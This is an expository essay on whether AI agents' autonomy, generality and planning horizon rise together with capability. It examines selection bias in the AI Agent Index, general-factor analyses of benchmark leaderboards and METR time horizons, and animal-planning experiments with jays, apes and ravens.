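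Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a cleaner case because users can change its autonomy with a setting while keeping the same Claude model. In plan mode it works much like a simple chatbot. With automatic approval on, it can take many steps with different tools before it returns to the user.

These comparisons support the claim that a designer, or even a user, can change a product's autonomy without changing the model. They also count against the idea that a general model automatically makes a product autonomous, because the same general models run in products at every level of autonomy. A model may still need a certain level of capability before people can sensibly let it work unsupervised. Morris and colleagues, as described by Lassiter and Bent, similarly suggest that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI capabilities advance. If every model in the Index is already capable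 enough for level 4, the Index would show no link between capability and autonomy even if such a threshold exists.

There is also little data for comparing models. Thirty products have autonomy ratings, but many share a model, so they provide far fewer than thirty independent observations of how models affect autonomy. Model family is also a crude measure of capability, since GPT-4o and the thinking version of GPT-5 belong to the same family even though the second is much better at long chains of reasoning. Nine of the enterprise platforms let customers choose among models from different companies, and the Index lists Comet's model only as "unsure".

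### What the entry rules leave out

The Index cannot show how the dimensions vary together among AI systems in general, because a system had to score fairly high on several of them to get in. The 2025 edition has four thresholds for agency:

- Autonomy of at least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which Staufer and colleagues equate with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.
- Goal complexity, which in practice means at least three reliable tool calls without help and the ability to work from a high-level request.
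- Interaction with the environment, including write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
- Generality across related tasks.

A separate rule admits only general-purpose products. Claude Code qualified because it can do other work by writing code, although Anthropic advertises it for programming. The team excluded GitHub Copilot's agent as too narrow. The final list also omits other candidates, including an automated scientist and agents for lawyers. Products must also meet minimum standards for popularity or for their developer's importance, so the list would probably miss an obscure but highly autonomous tool from a small company.

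The team seems to have applied some thresholds loosely. ChatGPT's entry lists only text and images as actions, which seems to conflict with the rule about write access, although ChatGPT can connect to outside tools. Even with a few generous decisions, the criteria still exclude a defibrillator because it lacks generality, and a chat model without tools because it doesn't interact enough with its environment.

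Statisticians call the resulting distortion range restriction. Height is a considerable help in basketball, but it predicts much less about who plays best among professionals than among adults in general. Nearly all professionals are tall, so although height still helps them, their small differences in height can't explain much of the difference in how well they play.

When selection depends on one variable, the correlation in the selected group is

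*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *r* is the correlation among all systems and *u* is the spread of that variable in the selected group, divided by its spread among all systems. Spread here means the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values lie from their average. If autonomy and generality correlate at 0.6 among all systems, and a catalogue includes only half the full spread of autonomy, then

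*r*′ = (0.6 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.854 ≈ 0.35

The formula assumes that a straight line relates generality to autonomy and that systems scatter equally widely around the line at every level of autonomy. At a correlation of 0.6, the line accounts for 36% of the variation in generality and the scatter accounts for the other 64%. Halving the spread of autonomy reduces the line's contribution to a quarter, from 36 parts to 9, and leaves the 64 parts of scatter unchanged. The line then accounts for 9 parts in 73, or about 12%, and the correlation, which is the square root of that share, falls to 0.35.

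A value of *u* near 0.5 is plausible for the 2025 edition. If AI systems were spread evenly over Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six levels of autonomy, and a catalogue kept only levels 3, 4 and 5, *u* would be 0.48. But nobody has measured how systems are actually spread, so the correlation among all systems can't be reliably estimated from the selected group.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.35 among 30 systems, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.63, which is compatible with both almost no relation and a strong one, even before correcting for selection. Range restriction also weakens negative correlations, so we could not tell from a weak correlation whether autonomous systems are generally broader or narrower than others.

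Selection on several variables needs a fuller model that describes how they all varied together before the selection. Suppose autonomy and generality each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6. The correlation falls to 0.41 in a catalogue that keeps only systems with above-average autonomy, and to 0.36 in one that keeps only systems above average on both.

A catalogue can also mislead in the opposite direction if it includes only systems with high total scores, because a system that is weak on one dimension must then be strong on the other to be included. In the same example, keeping the half of systems with the highest totals would reduce a correlation of 0.6 to 0.18. If the two dimensions were unrelated, the catalogue would show a correlation of −0.47, and a reader might conclude that making a system more autonomous makes it less general.

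### Whether the 2024 edition can fill the gap

The 2024 edition is larger and includes more specialised products, so it seems better suited to comparing autonomy with breadth. Casper and colleagues sorted its 67 systems into six domains: software engineering, computer use, general-purpose reasoning, scientific research, robotics, and a catch-all for niche applications such as LinkedIn's recruiting agents. They also published the full records.

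The 2024 edition, however, has no autonomy rating to cross-tabulate with other properties. The nearest fields are written notes on each system's planning, possible actions, user interface and any means of shutting it down. Someone could use the 67 records to assign each system one of Feng and colleagues' levels, but the notes were not written for that scale, and a list of a system's tools does not show how often it stops to ask the user.

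The six domains are also a poor measure of breadth. Fifty of the 67 systems (75%) are in software engineering or computer use. A coding assistant may be fairly narrow, while an agent that can operate any program on a computer may be broader than one that only reasons in text. The published total for these two domains so combines narrow systems with some of the broadest in the catalogue.

Even with wider entry rules, Casper and colleagues excluded tools that only propose fixes for software and many customer-service agents. They also required a meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, judged by Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. If they let strength on one characteristic make up for weakness on another, their selection could produce the false trade-off that comes from admitting systems by total score. The 2024 data might support a rough comparison among software agents,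 but not an estimate for AI systems as a whole.

The two editions of the AI Agent Index also don't establish a trend in autonomy, because the first had no autonomy levels. The Index's website describes levels as rising alongside the number of releases, but part of any rise within the 2025 edition could come from the arrival of browser agents rather than from existing products becoming more autonomous.

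The products have also changed since the team's cut-off date of 31 December 2025. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI discontinued Atlas less than nine months after its launch. OpenAI combined Atlas with its coding agent, Codex, in ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on a single project without continuous supervision. In this case, one product combines broad scope with long unattended work. A new edition would have to replace two of its 30 entries with one, and chat, browser and coding agents might no longer be separate categories.

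### Other catalogues

Other catalogues record several properties but have the same problems. *Profiling Agent Autonomy*, an online collection of results from agent tests, compares autonomy across kinds of work, skills, software frameworks and models. It reports slightly higher autonomy in engineering and design than in other work, and weaker results when agents have to find information or coordinate with others. But it bases autonomy on task complexity, so its figures are closer to measures of capability or goal complexity than of autonomy. In most kinds of work, researchers have tested agents only on fairly simple tasks, so a low score may mean that agents haven't been tested on harder ones.

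An anonymous website, the Agentic Directory, gives each product up to four points for each of five properties. Agentic Directory's *n8n* (2026) gives the product 3 for the ability to act, 2 for autonomy, 1 each for adaptation and memory, and 2 for safety, a total of 9 out of 20. The separate scores are useful, but none measures generality. The total is also odd, because a higher safety score makes a product count as more "agentic".

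The same entry shows how much a rating depends on where the rater draws the system's boundary. It rates a component of n8n, a tool for automating office work, and notes that most of the autonomy comes from the larger n8n system around it. The AI Agent Index instead rates the most capable agent that customers can readily build with n8n, and lists n8n among six platforms whose finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5.

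### A dataset that could answer the question

A better dataset would sample from a broad population, such as all automated products on sale in one country, without regard to how agentic each product is. It would include narrow machines such as defibrillators, general systems such as plain chatbots, and systems that are neither very autonomous nor very general. Staufer and colleagues' 65 rejected candidates would be a convenient start because they include several narrower products, but they are not enough, since the team found them by asking for agents that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots".

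Each row of the dataset would describe a product in one mode, with a given set of permissions, and name the exact model it uses. Claude Code in plan mode and Claude Code with automatic approval would therefore be separate rows. Researchers could then compare modes that share a model, and products that share a design but use different models. They would have to treat rows with the same model as related observations, because fifty products built on one model provide little evidence about how a different model would behave.

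Autonomy, planning horizon, goal-directedness, product generality, model generality, capability and efficacy would each need their own measure. For autonomy, raters could count how often a system needs a person during a normal task. For planning horizon, they could change a consequence many steps ahead and see whether the system's next action changes. Different people should rate different dimensions without seeing one another's scores. Otherwise, a rater impressed by a product's autonomy might also overrate its generality. The Index already partly does this by assigning each annotator certain fields instead of certain products.

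Researchers would need about 85 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many of the systems shared an AI model. They would also have to choose between counting every product equally, which gives dozens of defibrillator models more influence than ChatGPT, and weighting products by users, which gives ChatGPT more influence but makes the result depend heavily on what buyers choose. Both methods are reasonable, but they could produce correlations with opposite signs. Rating the same products every year, and their replacements when companies withdraw them, would distinguish changes within products from the arrival of new kinds of product.

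## Does one underlying capability raise everything?

The catalogues cover too few models to test whether capability raises several dimensions at once. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have been run on hundreds of models. If one general capability both widens the range of tasks a model can do and lets it finish longer ones, the models that do best on science exams should also do best on long tasks that use tools.

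### How to find a common factor

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Model | Science questions | Coding | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Science scores correlate at 0.8 with each of the other tests, and coding correlates with web tasks at 0.7. Principal component analysis puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. The best weights here are 0.59 for science and 0.57 for each of the others, so the first component is almost a plain average. It accounts for 84% of the total variation. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is the coding score minus the web score in this table. It accounts for another 10%, mostly because Model D codes much better than it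 browses.

Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. With a single factor, the model is

*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*f* + *e*ⱼ

where *z*ⱼ is a model's standardised score on test *j*, *f* is its level on the common factor, and *e*ⱼ is the part of the score that has nothing to do with the other tests. The loading *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on the factor. If one factor accounts for all the overlap, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.96 for science and 0.84 for the other two tests reproduce all three correlations in the table. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which comes to 91% for science and 70% for each of the others, or 77% on average. The first principal component has a higher figure, 84%, because it also absorbs some variation that belongs to only one test.

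Some component is always the largest, even in a table of random numbers. With five models and three tests, the largest component of random scores would usually account for more than half the variation. Statisticians therefore use parallel analysis: they generate many random tables of the same size and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of them.

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In people, the first component of test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in other animals.

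A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how broad any model's abilities are. If all five models scored 0 at folding laundry, adding that test would leave the factor unchanged, because their scores on it would not differ.

### One large component on a 2026 leaderboard

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs the leaderboard and tests every model with the same software. The analysis uses twelve benchmarks, four of them "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or jobs with several steps and tools. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and two benchmarks from the τ-Bench family simulate customer service. The subjects of the other eight include graduate-level science, physics research problems, long documents and following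 instructions.

Complete scores were available for 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation, as much as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks contain. In random tables of the same size, the first component explained more than 1.8 benchmarks' variation only 5% of the time. The second component explained 0.9 of a benchmark's variation, below its random threshold of 1.6, so Zhu's rule for counting factors supported only one. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

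In an exploratory analysis, Zhu also extracted three factors. All four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, which looks like an ability to do practical work. But a broad-knowledge quiz that penalises made-up answers loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. The factors also overlapped heavily, with the third correlating at about 0.7 with each of the other two. Few models on this leaderboard excel at practical work but do poorly on academic questions.

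A single number still loses some information. Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation in scores and the three factors explained 81%. On a benchmark where models typically differ by 10 points, the typical error would fall from 4.7 points to 4.3. The three factors did better with the two linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. Their advantage suggests that an average hides some of models' strengths and weaknesses, but it is weak evidence for a special ability to act with tools, because it was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks.

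### Newer models are better at almost everything

Children with larger shoe sizes tend to read better, but the correlation disappears among children of the same age. Release date might similarly explain why AI models' scores on different tests rise together, because a model from 2026 will beat a model from 2024 on almost any test, whether or not the tests call for the same ability. On Zhu's leaderboard, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the first factor.

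To adjust for this, Zhu fitted a trend line to each benchmark and analysed how far each configuration was above or below it. The first factor's share of common variance, which is the variation that the three factors explain together, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it includes no change. When Zhu kept only one configuration for each of the 89 models, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

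Even after the adjustment, parallel analysis supported only one factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got a similar result from 19 models and five older benchmarks. Removing the time trend reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

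Size and date have similar effects. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. According to Zhu's account of that work, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

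Whether to make these adjustments depends on the question. A company choosing between two models released this month needs to know how they differ apart from the general trend. But adjusting for that trend may remove too much when the question is whether the dimensions rise together. Newer models have had more computing power, more data and better training. If those raise every ability at once, they are a common cause that would make it hard to keep one ability low while the others rise.

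### Epoch AI's index and its second component

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17 (15 according to its description of the method). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models' ranks on a mathematics test therefore predict their ranks in coding almost as well as their ranks on another mathematics test. Some of these correlations use data from as few as five models.

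This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, though that figure is partly circular because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component accounts for only about half the variation, compared with 79.4% on Zhu's leaderboard. Epoch AI's tests are more varied and include video understanding and computer games. Many models have scores on only some of them, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. All the large weights on the first component are positive, so it still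 resembles an overall average.

The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work in a simulated company or builds a factory in a game, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest problems in an advanced mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

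This component describes what a model is good at relative to its general level, so a high score does not mean that the model is more capable overall. GPT-5 had one of the five lowest scores, though it was a strong model when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI thinks the component matches Anthropic's known priorities. If so, Anthropic improved its models' work as agents more than their mathematics.

### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

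Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and when it rises, everything improves. The most likely way to raise it is better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers fund all the improvements together because customers want models that can do many things.

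A school could see the same pattern for either reason. Pupils who are good at French may also be good at chemistry because some general aptitude helps with both, or because their parents pay for tutors in every subject. The marks would look much the same in both cases, but if the parents stopped paying for the chemistry tutor, the chemistry marks would fall only in the second.

If the contingent reading is right, a developer who wants to limit a model's ability to do long jobs with tools could train it to answer scientific questions and leave out the training for long jobs. The only obstacle would be commercial. If the deep reading is right, a model that is better at science would also be better at long jobs, so the developer would have to limit what the finished product is allowed to do.

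Epoch AI considers its second component weak evidence for the contingent reading. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. A company has less reason to buy accounting practice for its model if coding practice already makes the model good at accounting. This spending isn't conclusive evidence either, since specialised training may also improve other abilities.

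A better test would be whether the general factor still predicts which models do well on a task unlike anything in their training. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unfamiliar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, came fairly close to such a test. They first found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people, including one in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty.

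Scores on these tests correlated positively with the general benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts, but the models also had unexpected weaknesses. On one version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a written description that added no new information. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, while the models often failed to use the full history even though it was available to them. A general factor can therefore rank models fairly well but poorly predict which simple tasks they will fail.

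Both readings also apply only to the kind of model on these leaderboards. Nearly all of these models come from developers trying to build a general assistant. Narrow systems such as AlphaGo and Waymo's driving software don't appear because they cannot take an exam in graduate science. Including narrow systems would weaken the general factor, even if language models share a deep common ability.

### Weak and negative correlations

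Some researchers have found almost no link between general tests and agentic ones. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' scores on five general benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and code, with their scores on four agentic benchmarks, covering software repair, command-line use and customer service. Most of the correlations were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults.

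The comparison is unusual because it pairs general scores from base models, which have only gone through pretraining, with agentic scores from the finished versions of the same models. Developers do much of the training for agentic work after pretraining, and some do more of it than others. The scores come from the developers' own reports, which omit some scores, so different correlations are calculated from different sets of models.

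The general scores were also bunched together, which is another case of range restriction. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge test and on one of the mathematics tests, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from about 20 to over 60. If general and agentic scores correlate at 0.8 among all models, but a sample has only a fifth of the usual spread in general scores, the formula for range restriction gives an expected correlation of only 0.26 in the sample. With 12 models, the correlation would then be negative about one time in five by chance. Range restriction alone cannot turn a positive correlation negative, but here it weakens the correlation so much that chance, missing scores and differences in later training can determine its sign. Several negative results among the same dozen models are also not independent confirmations.

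Qin and colleagues also found evidence against a complete separation. They turned records of successful agents' work into multiple-choice and completion questions that a base model can answer, such as which step to take next. Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Much of a model's potential as an agent is therefore already present after pretraining, but the older tests detected it poorly. The models that did best also tended to do well across several kinds of agentic test.

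Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found a much closer link by choosing the questions carefully. Agentic tests are expensive, so they searched 19 ordinary benchmarks for cheaper questions that would predict the results. They tested the predictions for 14 models on four agentic benchmarks, using only the other models' results to make each prediction. About a hundred questions were enough to predict the scores with an average error below 4 percentage points and a rank correlation above 0.80.

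This result contradicts Qin and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. The ordinary benchmarks contain tens of thousands of questions, and Song and colleagues kept the ones that predicted best, some of which test planning or the use of software tools. An average over all the questions might predict less well. But the result does show that a short test can measure something related to success as an agent.

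### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. The analysis covers 39 models, but many scores are missing, so each comparison uses far fewer. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 64% among four models released after September 2024. Models that reason at length before answering had begun to appear by then.

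Krakauer attributes this to developers starting to take different approaches. In 2023 most were building larger versions of similar models, which improved at everything together. Later they specialised, using long chains of reasoning, tools and extra training in code. Because each period lasts a year or less, the general upward trend can't explain much of the difference between them.

The samples are too small to establish whether one underlying capability raises everything. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks to remove any real correlation, and the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in 5% of shuffles. With only four models, chance would produce a figure that high more often. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are insufficient to confirm a second component in any period.

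Saturated tests could also produce a decline. A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum, and the average score on Krakauer's five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two larger groups. As real differences between models shrink, luck and faulty answer keys account for more of the differences in their scores. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and random errors have the same standard deviation, a true correlation of 0.8 with some perfectly accurate test would be measured as 0.57. The general factor would seem to weaken even if the models' abilities were as closely linked as before.

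Krakauer also reports that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks are negative after subtracting the first component, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. Much of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself, because the first component is nearly the average of the five tests, and a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. Even with no real trade-off, the leftover scores would have an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer finds. Particular pairs may still be informative, such as advanced science and competition mathematics, which stay positively correlated after the subtraction.

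### How long a task models can finish

Zhu's economic benchmarks involve several steps, but they don't measure how task length affects success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs.

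METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This task length, called the horizon, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

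The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Fithian (2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

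Over several years, horizons follow general capability closely, but this is weak evidence that the two depend on the same ability. Epoch AI uses METR's data to illustrate the problem. The models run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in nearly the same order on any test. Comparing models from the same few months would be more informative. The nearest substitute is Zhu's date-adjusted analysis, where tests involving several steps and tools still shared a factor with academic tests. That supports a real link, but the tasks in those tests are much shorter than a week.

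METR's update also contains tasks whose results software can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, much more easily when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The contingent reading would predict this contrast between coding and judgement, because models have improved most where that training is easiest to supply. The contrast is also compatible with a single deep ability if tasks that need judgement are simply harder.

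A longer task time horizon is good evidence that a model is more capable, but only indirect evidence that it has a longer planning horizon, because it may do a week's work one short step at a time.

### What the tests hold constant

Benchmarks can't show whether autonomy rises with capability, because they give every model the same autonomy, and a correlation requires both to vary. On Zhu's leaderboard, the operator gives every model the same tools and the same permission to use them. In METR's tests, the model works alone because the researchers set it up that way.

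Benchmarks also provide little evidence about goal-directedness. Each task comes with an objective, usually a clear one, and the score depends on whether the model achieves it before the test ends. A model that pursues the objective can get the same score as one that follows a learned routine, and telling them apart would take a test like the spoiled-reward experiments with rats.

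## Planning ahead without general intelligence: evidence from animals

Dung expects long-term planning to go with general intelligence in animals as well as in AI systems. Animals are a good test of this because crows, apes and spiders have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years and live in very different ways. If planning requires broad intelligence, only species that are good at many things should plan well.

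Animals can prepare for the future without planning. Birds fly to warmer countries and bears hibernate before food runs out, but Yong (2008) notes in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that they are most likely reacting to signs that the season is changing. Reacting to these signs doesn't require any idea of winter.

### What an animal has to do to pass

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they do not currently have. This would mean that a thirsty elephant may walk a long way to water, but one that has just drunk its fill will never set off for water because it expects to be thirsty tomorrow.

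An experiment that could refute the hypothesis has to create a future need that differs from the animal's present one, in a new situation where inherited behaviour such as migration doesn't help. The experimenters must also not have rewarded the animal for the same act before, since it might then repeat the act from habit. Researchers therefore look closely at an animal's first attempt.

A bird that evolved to store food might plan ahead only when it hides nuts. Researchers call this domain-specific planning. Planning is flexible, or domain-general, if the animal can also do it for unrelated purposes, ideally in tasks its ancestors never faced.

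### Scrub-jays storing food for breakfast

In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested eight western scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide food and dig it up later. Yong describes a cage with a middle room and a room at each end. In the evening the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. After a night without food, they spent two hours of the morning in one of the end rooms. One end room always contained breakfast and the other never did.

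After three mornings in each room, the jays unexpectedly received whole nuts one evening, along with trays of sand in both end rooms. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that the jays stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The jays had already eaten that evening, and nobody had rewarded them for storing food in either room.

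The jays might simply have linked one room with hunger and hidden food wherever they had been hungry. So in a second experiment, they got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that normally lacked it.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, discuss two explanations that do not involve planning. One is that when a jay digs up food and finds it useful, it remembers hiding the food there and becomes more likely to hide food there again. In several other experiments, jays stored a food they were tired of but would want later. This explanation could account for those results, because the jays hid and recovered food over several rounds. It cannot explain Raby's results, because her jays stored food only once.

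The other explanation is compensatory caching, a tendency to put food where there has been little of it. This habit would spread a bird's stores widely and protect them from thieves, and it would produce both of Raby's results even if the birds were not planning for the next day.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching would lead to different choices. Eurasian jays visited rooms A, B and C in turn for nine days. In one version, some of them found food only on odd-numbered days, which meant twice in A, once in B and twice in C. A jay with the compensatory habit should therefore store most in B. On the tenth day, the birds would be due to visit A and would find no food there, because ten is even. A jay that planned for the next day should therefore store most in A.

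The six jays that completed this version did neither consistently. The statistical analysis put the probability of an even spread across the rooms at 72%, compensatory caching at 16% and planning at 0.2%. This is weak evidence against Raby's result, because the birds belonged to a different species, each was tested only once, and the pattern was harder to learn than one in which a room never has breakfast. But it leaves open how to explain the original result.

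Results from other species are mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, reports that Canada jays failed the breakfast test, although they too store food. Squirrel monkeys passed a test of whether they would act for a need they did not yet have, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail it. The review adds that some results in this field have not replicated.

It is also unclear how far ahead a jay plans when it hides food. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that jays stored food just as readily when they could recover it after 49 hours as after one. The jays may have valued the food equally after either delay, or they may not have represented the delay at all. If they did not represent it, eating a stored nut two days later would not be evidence of a two-day planning horizon.

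### Apes and ravens that save tools

Apes don't store food, so a specialised storing instinct cannot explain why they save tools for later. For *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from a set of objects, a quarter of which would work as tools. The ape had to leave the room, and the experimenters removed any objects it left behind. An hour later, it could return and use the tool if it had brought one. The apes took and kept suitable tools more often than expected by chance, and did so again when the delay was 14 hours.

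A control test checked whether the apes carried the tools out of habit or because they liked them. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that when there was no later task for the tool, two apes never brought it and two others seldom did. One orangutan in the study brought back the wrong tool and then reshaped it into one that worked.

Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), gave similar tests to five hand-raised ravens. Ravens store food, but they rarely use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In one task, a raven had to drop a stone into a box to release a reward. In the other, it had to trade a bottle-cap token with a person for food. Four ravens took part in each task, but the researchers dropped one from later tool tests because she had worked out how to open the box without the stone.

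An hour after seeing the box or the person, each raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held food that the raven could eat at once, though it was less tasty than the later reward.

| Experiment | Chose the stone | Chose the token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17-hour delay | 94% | 100% | 25% |
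| 15-minute delay, with food on the tray | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| Almost no delay, with food on the tray | 100% | 100% | 20% |

When there was no food on the tray, the ravens used 86% of the stones and 78% of the tokens they had chosen 15 minutes earlier. Kabadayi and Osvath stress two other results. All the ravens chose the useful object on their first trials, before they could have learned from the outcome, and in six cases out of eight they went on to use it. And when there was food on the tray, they gave up the useful object more often if the later reward was 15 minutes away than if it was close. If the ravens had chosen stones and tokens only because they liked them, the delay should have made no difference.

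These experiments test flexible planning better than Raby's experiment does, but are a weaker test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A raven that picks up a token probably wants the treat already, so it does not have to anticipate a future need that it doesn't feel now.

### How far simple learning can go

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ape and raven experiments with a model that has no picture of the future. It learns only from what happens immediately after each action. Lind's equations are

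Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *v* is the learned value of an action in response to a sight, and *w* is the learned value of the sight. The terms *u*′ and *w*′ are the inborn and learned values of whatever the animal sees next, and *α* sets the speed of learning. The model usually selects the action with the highest *v*, but sometimes selects another.

Suppose a raven in training picks up a token, sees the trader's hand, gives up the token and gets food worth 10. Let *α* be 0.5 and every learned value start at 0. After one round, the sight of the hand is worth 5 because it came just before food, while picking up the token is still worth 0. In the second round, picking up the token leads to a sight worth 5, so its value rises to 2.5, and the value of seeing the hand rises to 7.5. After the third round, picking up the token is worth 5. The useless objects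 have never led to food and are still worth 0.

The real ravens had 35 rounds of such training with the token before their first test, so they had a good reason to prefer it on the first trial even if they never thought about the trader's return. Ravens also habitually hide things, and they hid these objects, which may be why they still had them later. The model's equations don't depend on elapsed time, so it performs as well after a delay of 17 hours as after one of 15 minutes.

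Practice might explain the effect of delay, which looks like better evidence of foresight. Lind points out that the experiment with almost no delay came last, when the ravens had had the most practice. That practice alone could have strengthened their preference for the stone and the token over the food.

Lind's simulations matched the main patterns in both studies, and Lind concludes that associative learning could account for them completely. The match makes associative learning a possible explanation but doesn't establish that it is the right one. The match also depends on assuming that the animals already had everyday skills such as holding objects and moving between rooms.

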